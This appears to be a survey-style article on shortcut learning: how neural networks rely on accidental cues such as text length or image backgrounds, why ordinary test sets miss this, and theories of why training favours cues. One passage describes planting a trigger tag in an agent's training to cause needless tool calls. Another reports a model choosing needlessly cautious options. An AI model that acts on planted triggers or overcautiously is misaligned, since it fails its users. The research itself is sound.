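# Accidental patterns in training data that mislead neural networks on inputs people find easy

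## What it means for an easy input to mislead a model

Neural networks learn a task from examples, and nearly every collection of examples contains patterns unrelated to the task. A network can learn such a pattern along with the task or instead of it. It then does well as long as the pattern holds, but makes mistakes on inputs that break or imitate it, including inputs people find trivial.

Suppose a classifier learns to sort product reviews into positive and negative from data in which unhappy customers wrote at length and happy ones wrote a line or two. A rule based on length alone gets most of those reviews right. A network that has learned this rule will label a four-paragraph review negative even if every sentence praises the product, although any reader could see that the customer was delighted. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) created this situation deliberately in *Assessing the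 Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*. They trained a model on long negative and short positive reviews, and it classified every test review correctly when length and sentiment were linked in the same way, but none when they reversed the link.

### Cue, content and shortcut

In this example, length is the *cue*, a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Many papers call this a spurious feature. The *content* is the part of the input that does determine the right answer, which here is what the customer wrote about the product. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a cue and works only while the cue correlates with the right answer.

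A long complaint is an *agreeing example*, because the cue (length) and the content both point to "negative". The long glowing review is a *conflicting example*, because its content is positive but its length points to "negative". The *training distribution* is the population of inputs that the training examples came from. An *out-of-distribution* input is of a kind that is absent or very rare in that population.

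Statistics alone cannot sort cues from content. If $a$ is a property of the input and $y$ a label, a correlation between them means that

$$P(y \mid a) \neq P(y),$$

and this holds for the word "excellent" in a positive review just as it does for shortness. The difference lies in what people want the model to do. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the point with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. If the task is to classify the bird, the water behind it is a cue. If the task were to classify the habitat, the water would be content and the bird would be the cue.

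Surveys disagree about how strong a spurious correlation can be. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one label, so it doesn't determine the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* counts a correlation as spurious even when it has no exceptions in the data. The broader definition seems better here, because the model did worst when length completely separated the two classes in the altered review data.

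A model may not use every pattern in its training data that helps predict the label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" raises the odds of "contradiction" by a factor of 2.86. To test whether trained classifiers used such patterns, they had a language model edit each pattern out of the sentences while keeping the logical relation, and measured how much the classifiers' predictions changed. Of ten patterns that stood out in the data, the language model BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither model used it.

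### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

This behaviour is commonly named after Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. People tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. He stopped tapping at that signal, which von Osten did not know he was giving.

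The cue was reliable because the people who gave the horse sums usually knew the answers. Pfungst exposed it by keeping the arithmetic the same and removing the cue, and most tests for shortcuts still use this basic design. The horse's name is also still in use, as in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026).

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made "shortcut learning" a general term and argued that many known failures had one underlying form. For example, image classifiers that recognised cows on grass missed them on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia in the training data because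 pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

In a toy experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the objects could appear in other places. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People assume the task is to classify by shape, but the other rules fit the training images equally well, and the network had learned to use location.

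Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible decision rules into nested sets: those that fit the training data, those that also work on new examples from the same distribution, and the few that still work when the distribution changes. A shortcut is a rule that works on the new examples but fails after the change. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, the model has memorised its training examples and already fails on new ones. Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary for this problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found separate communities working on it under different names and citing mostly their own members.

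### Three ways an easy input can mislead

**The cue contradicts the content.** The long glowing review is one example. Another is a question that spread across social media in February 2026: someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, so should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put such questions to seven models, with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is right at every distance, but six of the seven preferred walking when the car wash was near and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. The need to bring the car shifted preferences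 towards driving, but they still depended on distance. The study measured behaviour, so it doesn't show which training texts taught the models to connect short trips with walking.

**The cue takes a value that training never covered.** The training data leaves open what the model should do at that value, so the cue does not point to a wrong answer. A person who has seen a few short strings written backwards can reverse a long one. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024) reports that small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were trained on such tasks and failed as soon as the strings were longer than those in training.

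**Someone adds the cue on purpose.** Zavoral and colleagues note in passing that an adversary may present inputs that exploit spurious characteristics of the training set, and that "The result looks trivial to humans but confuses the model." *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) demonstrates this with an AI agent that could call a search engine or run Python code. During training, the researchers marked factual questions, for which searching was useful, with a tag worded like an entry in a web index. When they later attached the tag to mathematics problems, needless searches rose by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2 on another. But a model does not always learn a planted cue. In the reverse experiment, the researchers attached code-related tags to mathematics problems in training, where code was useful. Attaching those tags to factual questions then caused almost no needless use of Python on one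 test set and at most a small rise on another.

In that experiment the same people planted the cue and used it. An adversary may not need to plant anything if the training data already contain a suitable cue by accident. In either case intent changes the frequency. Conflicting examples that arise by chance are usually rare, while an adversary can make every single input a conflicting one. (Changes to an image too small for people to notice are a neighbouring kind of attack, which Geirhos and colleagues also trace in part to shortcuts.)

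### Failures with other causes

A model can fail on an easy input because its visual perception is weak, without any cue being involved. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about images, each of which three people had independently answered correctly, and removed those that a model could answer from the text alone. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% in at least one of three attempts, and no model exceeded 27.5% on counting. Su and colleagues had also removed questions that models already found easy, so these figures do not show how often models fail at everyday vision. The text filter rules out cues in the wording of a question but not in the images, and Su and colleagues do not claim to establish why a model failed.

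Counting errors can have causes other than poor vision. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model counted black stones in pictures of a Go board perfectly up to 49, the largest number in its visual training data, but its accuracy fell to almost zero just above that. It could count characters in text up to 99, so it could produce the larger numbers. The researchers traced the fault to the step that turns a perceived quantity into a number word. This resembles the string-reversal failure, except that the number of stones is what the model has to report, not an incidental cue.

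Tokenization is another cause. A language model receives text as *tokens* rather than letter by letter. Tokens are words, word pieces or symbols that the model handles as single units. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses this to explain why models long miscounted the r's in "strawberry". However, when Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models about the letters in a large sample of words, the way a word split into tokens mattered little for counting letters. The length of the word and the true count mattered more. Longer tokens did go with more errors when the models had to say where a letter stood.

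One kind of failure can also turn into another. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models of November 2025 answered the plain strawberry question correctly but still made mistakes on slight variants, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. If so, a failure caused by a weakness with letters has become one in which familiar wording cues a stored answer.

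The practical way to tell these causes apart is Pfungst's method of changing the cue while keeping the content the same. A model that cannot make out the letters or the stones should do about equally badly whether the cue agrees or conflicts with the content, while a model with a shortcut does well when they agree and badly when they conflict.

### Why ordinary testing misses the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on examples that they set aside from the same collection as the training data. The test examples then contain the same cue in the same proportion. Suppose that 95% of them are agreeing examples, on which the model is 99% accurate, and 5% are conflicting examples, on which it is 20% accurate. Its average accuracy is

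$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.9505,$$

or 95.05%, which looks like a good classifier. If the model then meets a population with the proportions reversed, the same calculation gives

$$0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.2395,$$

or 23.95%. The model is the same in both cases and only the mixture has changed. Each percentage point of the population that moves from agreeing to conflicting costs 0.79 points of accuracy.

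The problem gets worse when we compare two models. A hypothetical second classifier ignores the cue and is 94% accurate on every kind of example.

| Test population | Model with the shortcut | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% agreeing, 5% conflicting | 95.05% | 94% |
| Half and half | 59.5% | 94% |
| 5% agreeing, 95% conflicting | 23.95% | 94% |

If a model that relies on a shortcut scores higher on the ordinary test set, a developer who chooses by that score will pick it. Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test sets often share the training data's spurious correlations, so the model's average score stays high throughout model selection and overstates how well it will do on other data.

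The remedy on the measuring side is to score the groups separately. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst:

$$\min_{g}\; P(\text{correct answer} \mid g),$$

where each group $g$ combines one label with one value of the cue. For the two classifiers above it is 20% and 94%, whatever the mixture. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used this measure on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training early, the average was still 93.8% and the worst group was at 6.7%. Part of the counted error may lie in the labels, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via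 Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points to three landbird species that the dataset lists as waterbirds. That can hardly explain a gap of 87 points, and the pattern recurs on other data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to detect toxic online comments and measured 92.59% on average against 58.97% for the worst combination of label and demographic group mentioned.

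The worst group is usually a conflicting one, but not always. Li and colleagues wrote 100 everyday scenarios in two versions that differ by a minimal edit, such as moving a couch instead of a lamp. The tempting option is wrong in the conflicting version, because of an unstated requirement, and right in the agreeing version. All ten models they tested did worse on the agreeing versions. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no mistakes on the conflicting versions but chose the needlessly cautious option in 18% of the agreeing ones, compared with about 10% for human raters. A test with only conflicting examples would have given it a near-perfect score.

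## Why training picks up the accidental pattern

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, until it does well on the training examples. The procedure doesn't distinguish accidental cues from content. It strengthens the weights on whichever feature lowers the error fastest, which is often the cue. This can happen even in a model with only two weights.

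### A two-feature example

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The cue $x_1$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label in 95% of examples. The content feature $x_2$ equals $0.3y$, so its sign always matches the label, but it is smaller than the cue. In the product reviews, $x_1$ would be the review's length, short or long, and $x_2$ would be a weak but always correct signal of the customer's opinion. The model computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts its sign. An example's *margin* $m$ is the label times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is right.

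The usual measure of error for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, which for this model is

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. With this loss, each example pushes the weights in the direction $y\,(x_1, x_2)$ with a force of $1/(1+e^{m})$. The force is close to 1 for an example that the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one that it gets confidently right.

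Start with both weights at zero. Every margin is then zero and every example pushes with force $\tfrac12$. The average of $yx_1$ is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ and the average of $yx_2$ is $0.3$, so one step at a learning rate of 1 gives

$$w_1 = 0.45, \qquad w_2 = 0.15.$$

An agreeing example now has a margin of $0.45 + 0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.495$. A conflicting one has

$$-0.45 + 0.15 \times 0.3 = -0.405,$$

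and the model misclassifies it. After a single step the model is 95% accurate and follows the cue completely. The content is the more reliable feature, but the first step depends on size as well as reliability. The content feature would need a size of about 0.95 instead of 0.3 for that step to get the conflicting examples right.

### What longer training does

If training continues, the model soon classifies the agreeing examples by large margins, so they change the weights less and less. It still gets the conflicting examples badly wrong, so each of those has nearly its maximum effect. The cue's weight climbs to about 2.5, where the two groups' effects on it cancel, and then starts to fall. Both groups keep raising the content weight, and after roughly 260 steps the model classifies the conflicting examples correctly.

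The eventual outcome follows from a known result about gradient descent on this loss. If some linear classifier can get every training example right, the weights turn towards the *largest-margin solution*, meaning the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Here the agreeing and conflicting examples require

$$w_1 + 0.3w_2 \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 + 0.3w_2 \ge 1.$$

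Adding the two inequalities gives $w_2 \ge 10/3$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 10/3$, so the largest-margin solution gives the cue no weight.

Without conflicting examples in the training data, the second inequality disappears. The smallest weights are then proportional to $(1, 0.3)$, and a conflicting example has a margin of about $-0.83$. More training cannot fix this, because every training example pushes the weights in the same direction, $(1, 0.3)$, which only makes the weight vector longer.

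| Conflicting examples in training | Steps until the model gets them right | Final direction of the weights (cue, content) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 260 | (0, 1) |
| 0.1% | more than 19,000 | (0, 1) |
| None | never | (1, 0.3) |

So a few conflicting examples change the outcome altogether, although their share decides how long the change takes.

Even when training does reduce the network's reliance on the cue, it does so slowly. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved that, for the same kind of dataset, the cue's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. A stronger correlation makes it shrink more slowly. In the example with 5% conflicting examples, the cue's weight settles near 1.47 while the content weight keeps growing. It takes around 60 million steps,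 far more than any real training run, before the cue contributes a tenth as much to the score as the content does.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested for this effect in neural networks. They took a dataset with equally many agreeing and conflicting images and copied the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new points, so the largest-margin solution stays the same, yet the networks relied more on the cue.

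### How a model can fit conflicting examples and keep the cue

The two-feature model overstates how much conflicting examples help, because it can only fit them by using the content. Real inputs have thousands of other properties, which a network can use to memorise those examples instead.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added this to a nearly identical example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their content feature always matched the label, while the cue was ten times as large and matched it 90% of the time. They added 298 features of pure noise and trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. The model classified every training example correctly, including those where the cue didn't match the label. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time, and it was still worse than guessing after 50,000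 passes through the training data.

The model had used the noise features to fit the conflicting examples, each of which has its own random pattern across those features. If the weights shift towards these patterns, the margins of the conflicting examples rise in proportion to the number of noise features, while the margins of the other examples change by random amounts that grow only with the square root of that number. With enough noise features, the model can therefore classify the conflicting examples correctly without misclassifying the others. This doesn't help with a new conflicting example, which has a different pattern. Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the content if the cue is large enough, there are enough noise features and fewer than a tenth of the training examples conflict. This can happen even when the model has fewer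 weights than training examples.

Noise is not the only reason. In real images the content is not one tidy number, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate images by content alone grow with the number of images. A model can save on weights by letting the cue handle the many agreeing examples and using the content only for the few that conflict. For a cue of size 1, they proved that its weight in the largest-margin solution is at least

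$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}},$$

where $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ is the size of the content weights needed for the conflicting examples alone and $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ the size needed for all of them. If the first is 4% of the second, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to flip any example whose margin was 1. The proof takes the growth in weights as an observed fact and doesn't explain it.

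Because networks can fit individual examples, they can also learn a cue from very few of them. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, in datasets of at least 50,000 examples, one to three training examples with an added pattern were enough for networks to associate the pattern with a class. Adding the pattern to test images then noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. A pattern that rare would barely affect statistics for the whole dataset.

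### Simplicity, starvation and availability

In the two-feature model, training picks up the cue because it is bigger. Neural networks can also rely on a feature because classifying with it takes a simpler rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this idea of *simplicity bias* precise in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four.

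In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data in which one simple feature and many complex five-band features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling all the complex features did not affect how well the networks separated the classes, while scrambling the simple one reduced their performance to chance. This held even with 249 complex features. Networks trained without the simple feature used the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

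The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified by the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

These networks never saw an example where the simple feature failed, so Shah and colleagues also trained networks on data where the simple feature was only 95% predictive and each complex feature was still perfectly predictive. The networks still ignored the complex features. Their test accuracy was about 95%, but their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that they had memorised most of the exceptions, much as the linear model did with its noise features.

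This work need not contradict the large-margin explanation, because the two groups measure different margins. Puli and colleagues attribute the problem to training that favors the largest margin, whereas Shah and colleagues find that networks end up with a small margin when a boundary that used every feature would have a much larger one. In a linear model, the margin is measured in the space of the original inputs. A deep network first transforms its inputs, and it can have a large margin in the transformed space while its boundary runs very close to the original inputs.

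#### Why the content does not catch up

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) explain in *Gradient Starvation* why a network that has found an easy feature can fail to learn others. Once the cue alone gives an example a margin of 3, the force $1/(1+e^{m})$ from the two-feature example falls below 0.05, down from 0.5 at the start. The example still contains information about the content, but it no longer moves the weights enough for the network to learn it. They illustrate this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that has learned to read the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training does little to teach it chess, even though the book contains everything it would need.

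The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, who used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. The later paper gives a formal definition. If $s_1$ is the strength of feature 1 in the training data and $z_2^*$ is how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

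$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, when strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with the cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. The proof covers two classes and very wide networks whose behaviour is close to linear in their weights, so for ordinary networks the case rests on experiments.

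One of these used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network was 94.6% accurate on average but 40.4% accurate on blond men. When the researchers added a penalty that discourages extreme scores, so that examples keep influencing training for longer, accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, as the theory predicts, although they tuned the penalty separately for each class. In another experiment, on coloured digits, a network with such a penalty still learned the colour cue but also learned the digits' shapes. This suggests that the errors there came more from failing to learn the shapes than from learning the cue.

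The coloured-digit experiment is weaker evidence that networks neglect the better feature. The researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so shape could predict at most 75% of the training labels, while colour matched 80% to 90% of them. Even an ideal learner with no other information would have preferred colour.

#### Separating how easy a feature is from how well it predicts

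*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) starts from that ambiguity. It argues that "strength", as the theory of gradient starvation defines it, mixes two properties. *Predictivity* is how often a feature indicates the right label. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input, for example because it is large, appears many times or needs little transformation.

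Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could vary a cue and a content feature independently, then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Some use of a cue can be sensible, because the cue may help when the content feature is right only 90% of the time, for example. They therefore counted a network's reliance on the cue as bias only to the extent that it exceeded the best classifier's.

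When the cue and the content were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the cue was available enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. For example, they relied more on a cue that was right 85% of the time than on content that was right 90% of the time when the cue was 64 times as large. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Enlarging the cue's shape had a similar effect in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square.

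Linear models showed little of this bias, unlike those in the examples above, because the classes in these data overlap. With overlapping classes, a linear model has one best set of weights, and doubling the size of a feature only halves its best weight. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, as in the earlier examples, the loss has no minimum, and a feature's size still affects what the model learns.

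Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for networks with one layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network relies more on the feature with the larger value of $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ measures how far apart it puts the two classes. By this rule, a cue with 85% predictivity would need only about 1.24 times the scale of content with 90% predictivity for the network to rely more on the cue. The derivation assumes a very wide network and approximates its exact formula, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the figure of 1.24.

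The researchers also found that networks trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted rose when the researchers made the bird larger or removed patches or colour from the background. None of these changes was designed to make the background less predictive, so the results are good evidence that availability separately affects what networks rely on.

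The three accounts are therefore largely compatible. Simplicity helps make a feature available, and starvation explains how a feature that gains an early advantage keeps it. The accounts differ more on how completely the cue displaces the content. Shah and colleagues found networks that ignored the content entirely, while the CelebA and Waterbirds networks used both features but gave the cue too much weight.

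### A proof for a cue that competes with a harder rule

Most of the proofs so far concern linear models or networks that behave almost like linear models. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small two-layer network that learns its own features, with both layers trained at once on the usual loss.

Each input in their setting is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

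$$y = -x_1x_2,$$

so it is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they match. This is the XOR, or "exclusive or", rule. Neither number says anything about the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue. It equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is thus the share of conflicting examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a batch of examples, here a fresh batch every time.

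Their main theorem says that if $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, then after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the network is almost certain to satisfy

$$\text{accuracy on agreeing examples} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy on conflicting examples} \le d^{-C}$$

for some large constant $C$. As $d$ grows, the network gets nearly all agreeing examples right and nearly all conflicting ones wrong. Without the cue, about the same amount of training would be enough to learn XOR.

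The proof follows the weights through training:

- In a very short opening phase, the sign of each hidden unit's weight on the cue comes to match the sign of its output weight, so that every unit pushes the prediction towards the cue.
- The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. Those on the XOR pattern grow at a similar percentage rate, but from a contribution that is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. At this stage the cue isn't yet holding the content back; it just has a big head start.
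- For most of the remaining time, agreeing examples have large margins and push only weakly. Growth of the cue slows down, and growth of the XOR weights almost stops. This is gradient starvation again, now in a network that is not close to linear.

The theorem applies only when the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. It describes the network at one moment in training and doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR later. For a fixed share of conflicting examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and a calculation for one idealised unit. In a simulation with 100 numbers per input and a large enough share of conflicting examples, the cue's weights grew, overshot and began to shrink, and several units picked up XOR around step 500, but the network still kept the cue.

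The idealised calculation gives the rate at which the XOR weight grows once the cue has settled:

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.28 when 5% of examples conflict and 0.014 when 0.1% do, so the content takes roughly twenty times as long to grow by the same factor. In the two-feature example too, conflicting examples eventually lead the network to learn the content, but when they are rare, training may end before that happens.

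### Where networks store the cue

In those simulations the hidden units split into two groups, one that responded to the cue and one that responded to XOR. If the units in larger networks split as cleanly, engineers could find and remove the ones that respond to the cue, or retrain the last layer to ignore them.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares larger image networks trained on data with a cue to networks trained on clean data, and estimates how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy on clean test images. No single layer was responsible. The shallow layers, which process the input first, mostly contributed by encoding the cue, while the deep layers mostly contributed by losing information about the content. The pattern also varied between datasets and architectures, so a repair aimed at one layer may work in one network and fail in another.

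Researchers have also scored individual neurons by how much each depends on the cue. In convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main kinds of image network, they found that the cue and the content were only partly separated, and that the degree of separation depended on the architecture. Some neurons respond to both, so switching one off removes some of the content along with the cue.

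These neuron scores build on explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an input or a network matters to a prediction. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature salience* that such explanations mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, not how well it predicts the label. The scores could therefore make a conspicuous cue look more important to the network than it is. Retraining with and without the cue, as in the layer study, avoids this problem because it measures the cue's effect on accuracy.

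## Length of the input as a cue to the answer

When one class tends to have longer texts than another, length is one of the easiest cues for a network to pick up, because using it requires no grasp of language. Baillargeon and Lamontagne encountered this problem in insurance, where they wanted to warn analysts early about claims that would become very costly. The files on those claims differ in length from ordinary ones. Most public datasets have no such difference, so the researchers introduced one for their experiments.

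### Cutting the training data so that length gives the answer

They used four datasets: Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, the sentence pairs of MNLI, and QNLI, which pairs a question with a sentence that may or may not answer it. They deleted training examples until each class had its own range of lengths. For Yelp, they dropped positive reviews longer than 127 tokens and negative reviews shorter than that.

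They then divided the test examples by the same cut-offs. "Gap-test" contains the examples in which length and label go together as they did in training. "Reverse-test" contains the rest, which for Yelp means long positive reviews and short negative ones. They further trained a pretrained RoBERTa model on each altered dataset.

| Dataset | Lengths kept in training (tokens) | Link kept | Link reversed | Unaltered test set |
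|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | positive below 92, negative above | 100% | 0% | 53.4% |
| Yelp | positive below 127, negative above | 100% | 0% | 56.0% |
| QNLI | entailment up to 48, the rest above | 100% | 0% | 46.3% |
| MNLI | entailment up to 31, neutral 32–45, contradiction above 45 | 100% | 13.3% | 34.1% |

Even the 13.3% on MNLI is far below the 33% that guessing among three classes would give. A RoBERTa trained on the unaltered Yelp data scored 98.0% on one half and 97.1% on the other, so the reversed examples are not harder in themselves. On the unaltered Yelp test set, which mixes the two halves, that model scored 97.6%, while the one trained on altered data scored 56.0%, barely above the 50% that guessing would give.

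Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are so large that this matters little. On Yelp, Electra, BigBird and a larger RoBERTa also scored 100% when the link between length and answer was kept and under 0.03% when it was reversed.

Real classes rarely separate this cleanly, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also let the two length ranges overlap to different degrees.

| Overlap in length | Amazon, link kept | Amazon, link reversed | Yelp, link kept | Yelp, link reversed |
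|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (about 90%) | 95% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 97% | 77% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 98% | 38% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 99% | 15% | 100% | 19% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At 50% overlap, the Yelp training set had positive reviews of up to 230 tokens and negative reviews of 90 tokens or more. Between 90 and 230 tokens, a review could have either label, so the model had to use its content. Outside that range, length alone determined the label, and the 43% accuracy suggests that the model did not apply what it had learned within the range to reviews outside it. Accuracy recovered when Baillargeon and Lamontagne removed the reviews outside that range. In the columns where the test data keep the link between length and label, accuracy rises as the problem gets worse, so a developer whose test data share the skew would see the model appear to improve.

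To find out where in the network this happens, they trained one part of RoBERTa at a time on altered data. The embedding layer turns tokens and their positions into numbers, the encoder layers combine these, and the classification head converts the result into a label. Training only the encoder reproduced the full effect, with 100% on Gap-test and 0% on Reverse-test. Training only the head gave 98% and 51%, so the pretrained encoder's output already contains usable information about length. Training only the embeddings gave 54% and 55%. This version of the model was close to chance on every test and had learned neither length nor sentiment, so the result is weak evidence about whether embeddings could carry the cue.

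### Length cues in data that nobody altered

Examples in different classes can differ in length because people produced them in different ways. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) documented this for SNLI, a predecessor of MNLI. Crowd workers received a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the first (entailed), one that might be true (neutral) and one that had to be false. Half of the written sentences with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed, where an even spread would give a third. Workers may have produced many entailed sentences by deleting words from the original. In 8.8% of entailed sentences, every word also occurred in the original, compared with 0.2% in the other two classes. The pattern was weaker in MNLI.

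Other datasets of this kind have a different length pattern or none. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that the classes in the medical dataset MedNLI average 5.6, 5.2 and 5.6 words. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, entailed sentences tend to be the longest and neutral ones the shortest, the reverse of the pattern a model would learn from SNLI. A rule that ranks sentences by length and assigns labels in that order gets 39% of the normal set right and 54% of the hard set. The paper attributes the 54% to a surplus of entailed sentences.

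A fake-news dataset in Urdu has a much larger difference. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found that fake articles in the Ax-to-Grind corpus average 117 words and real ones 35. The real articles tend to be brief news dispatches, while many fakes are long opinion-style pieces from misinformation sites. Haroon trained the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa on this corpus and tested it on another, Notri-Fact, where real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 99.7% of them fake, although half were real. In the other direction, from the corpus with equal lengths to the one with unequal lengths, the model still did reasonably well, with an F1 of 0.771. (F1 combines the share of a class that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. A perfect score is 1.)

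Haroon reports an F1 of 0.005, averaged over both classes, for the failed transfer, but this can't be right because accuracy was 50.1%. The counts fit 0.005 as the score for real articles alone, and the average comes to about 0.34. The failure is still complete, but its cause is less certain. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words, F1 on that corpus fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model could classify those articles well without most of the length difference. Haroon did not then test the model trained on shortened articles against the other corpus, which would have been the direct test. The corpora also differ in subject, with politics prominent in one and cricket and film in the other. Length is the most likely reason the model calls nearly everything fake, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

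#### Isolating length in program code

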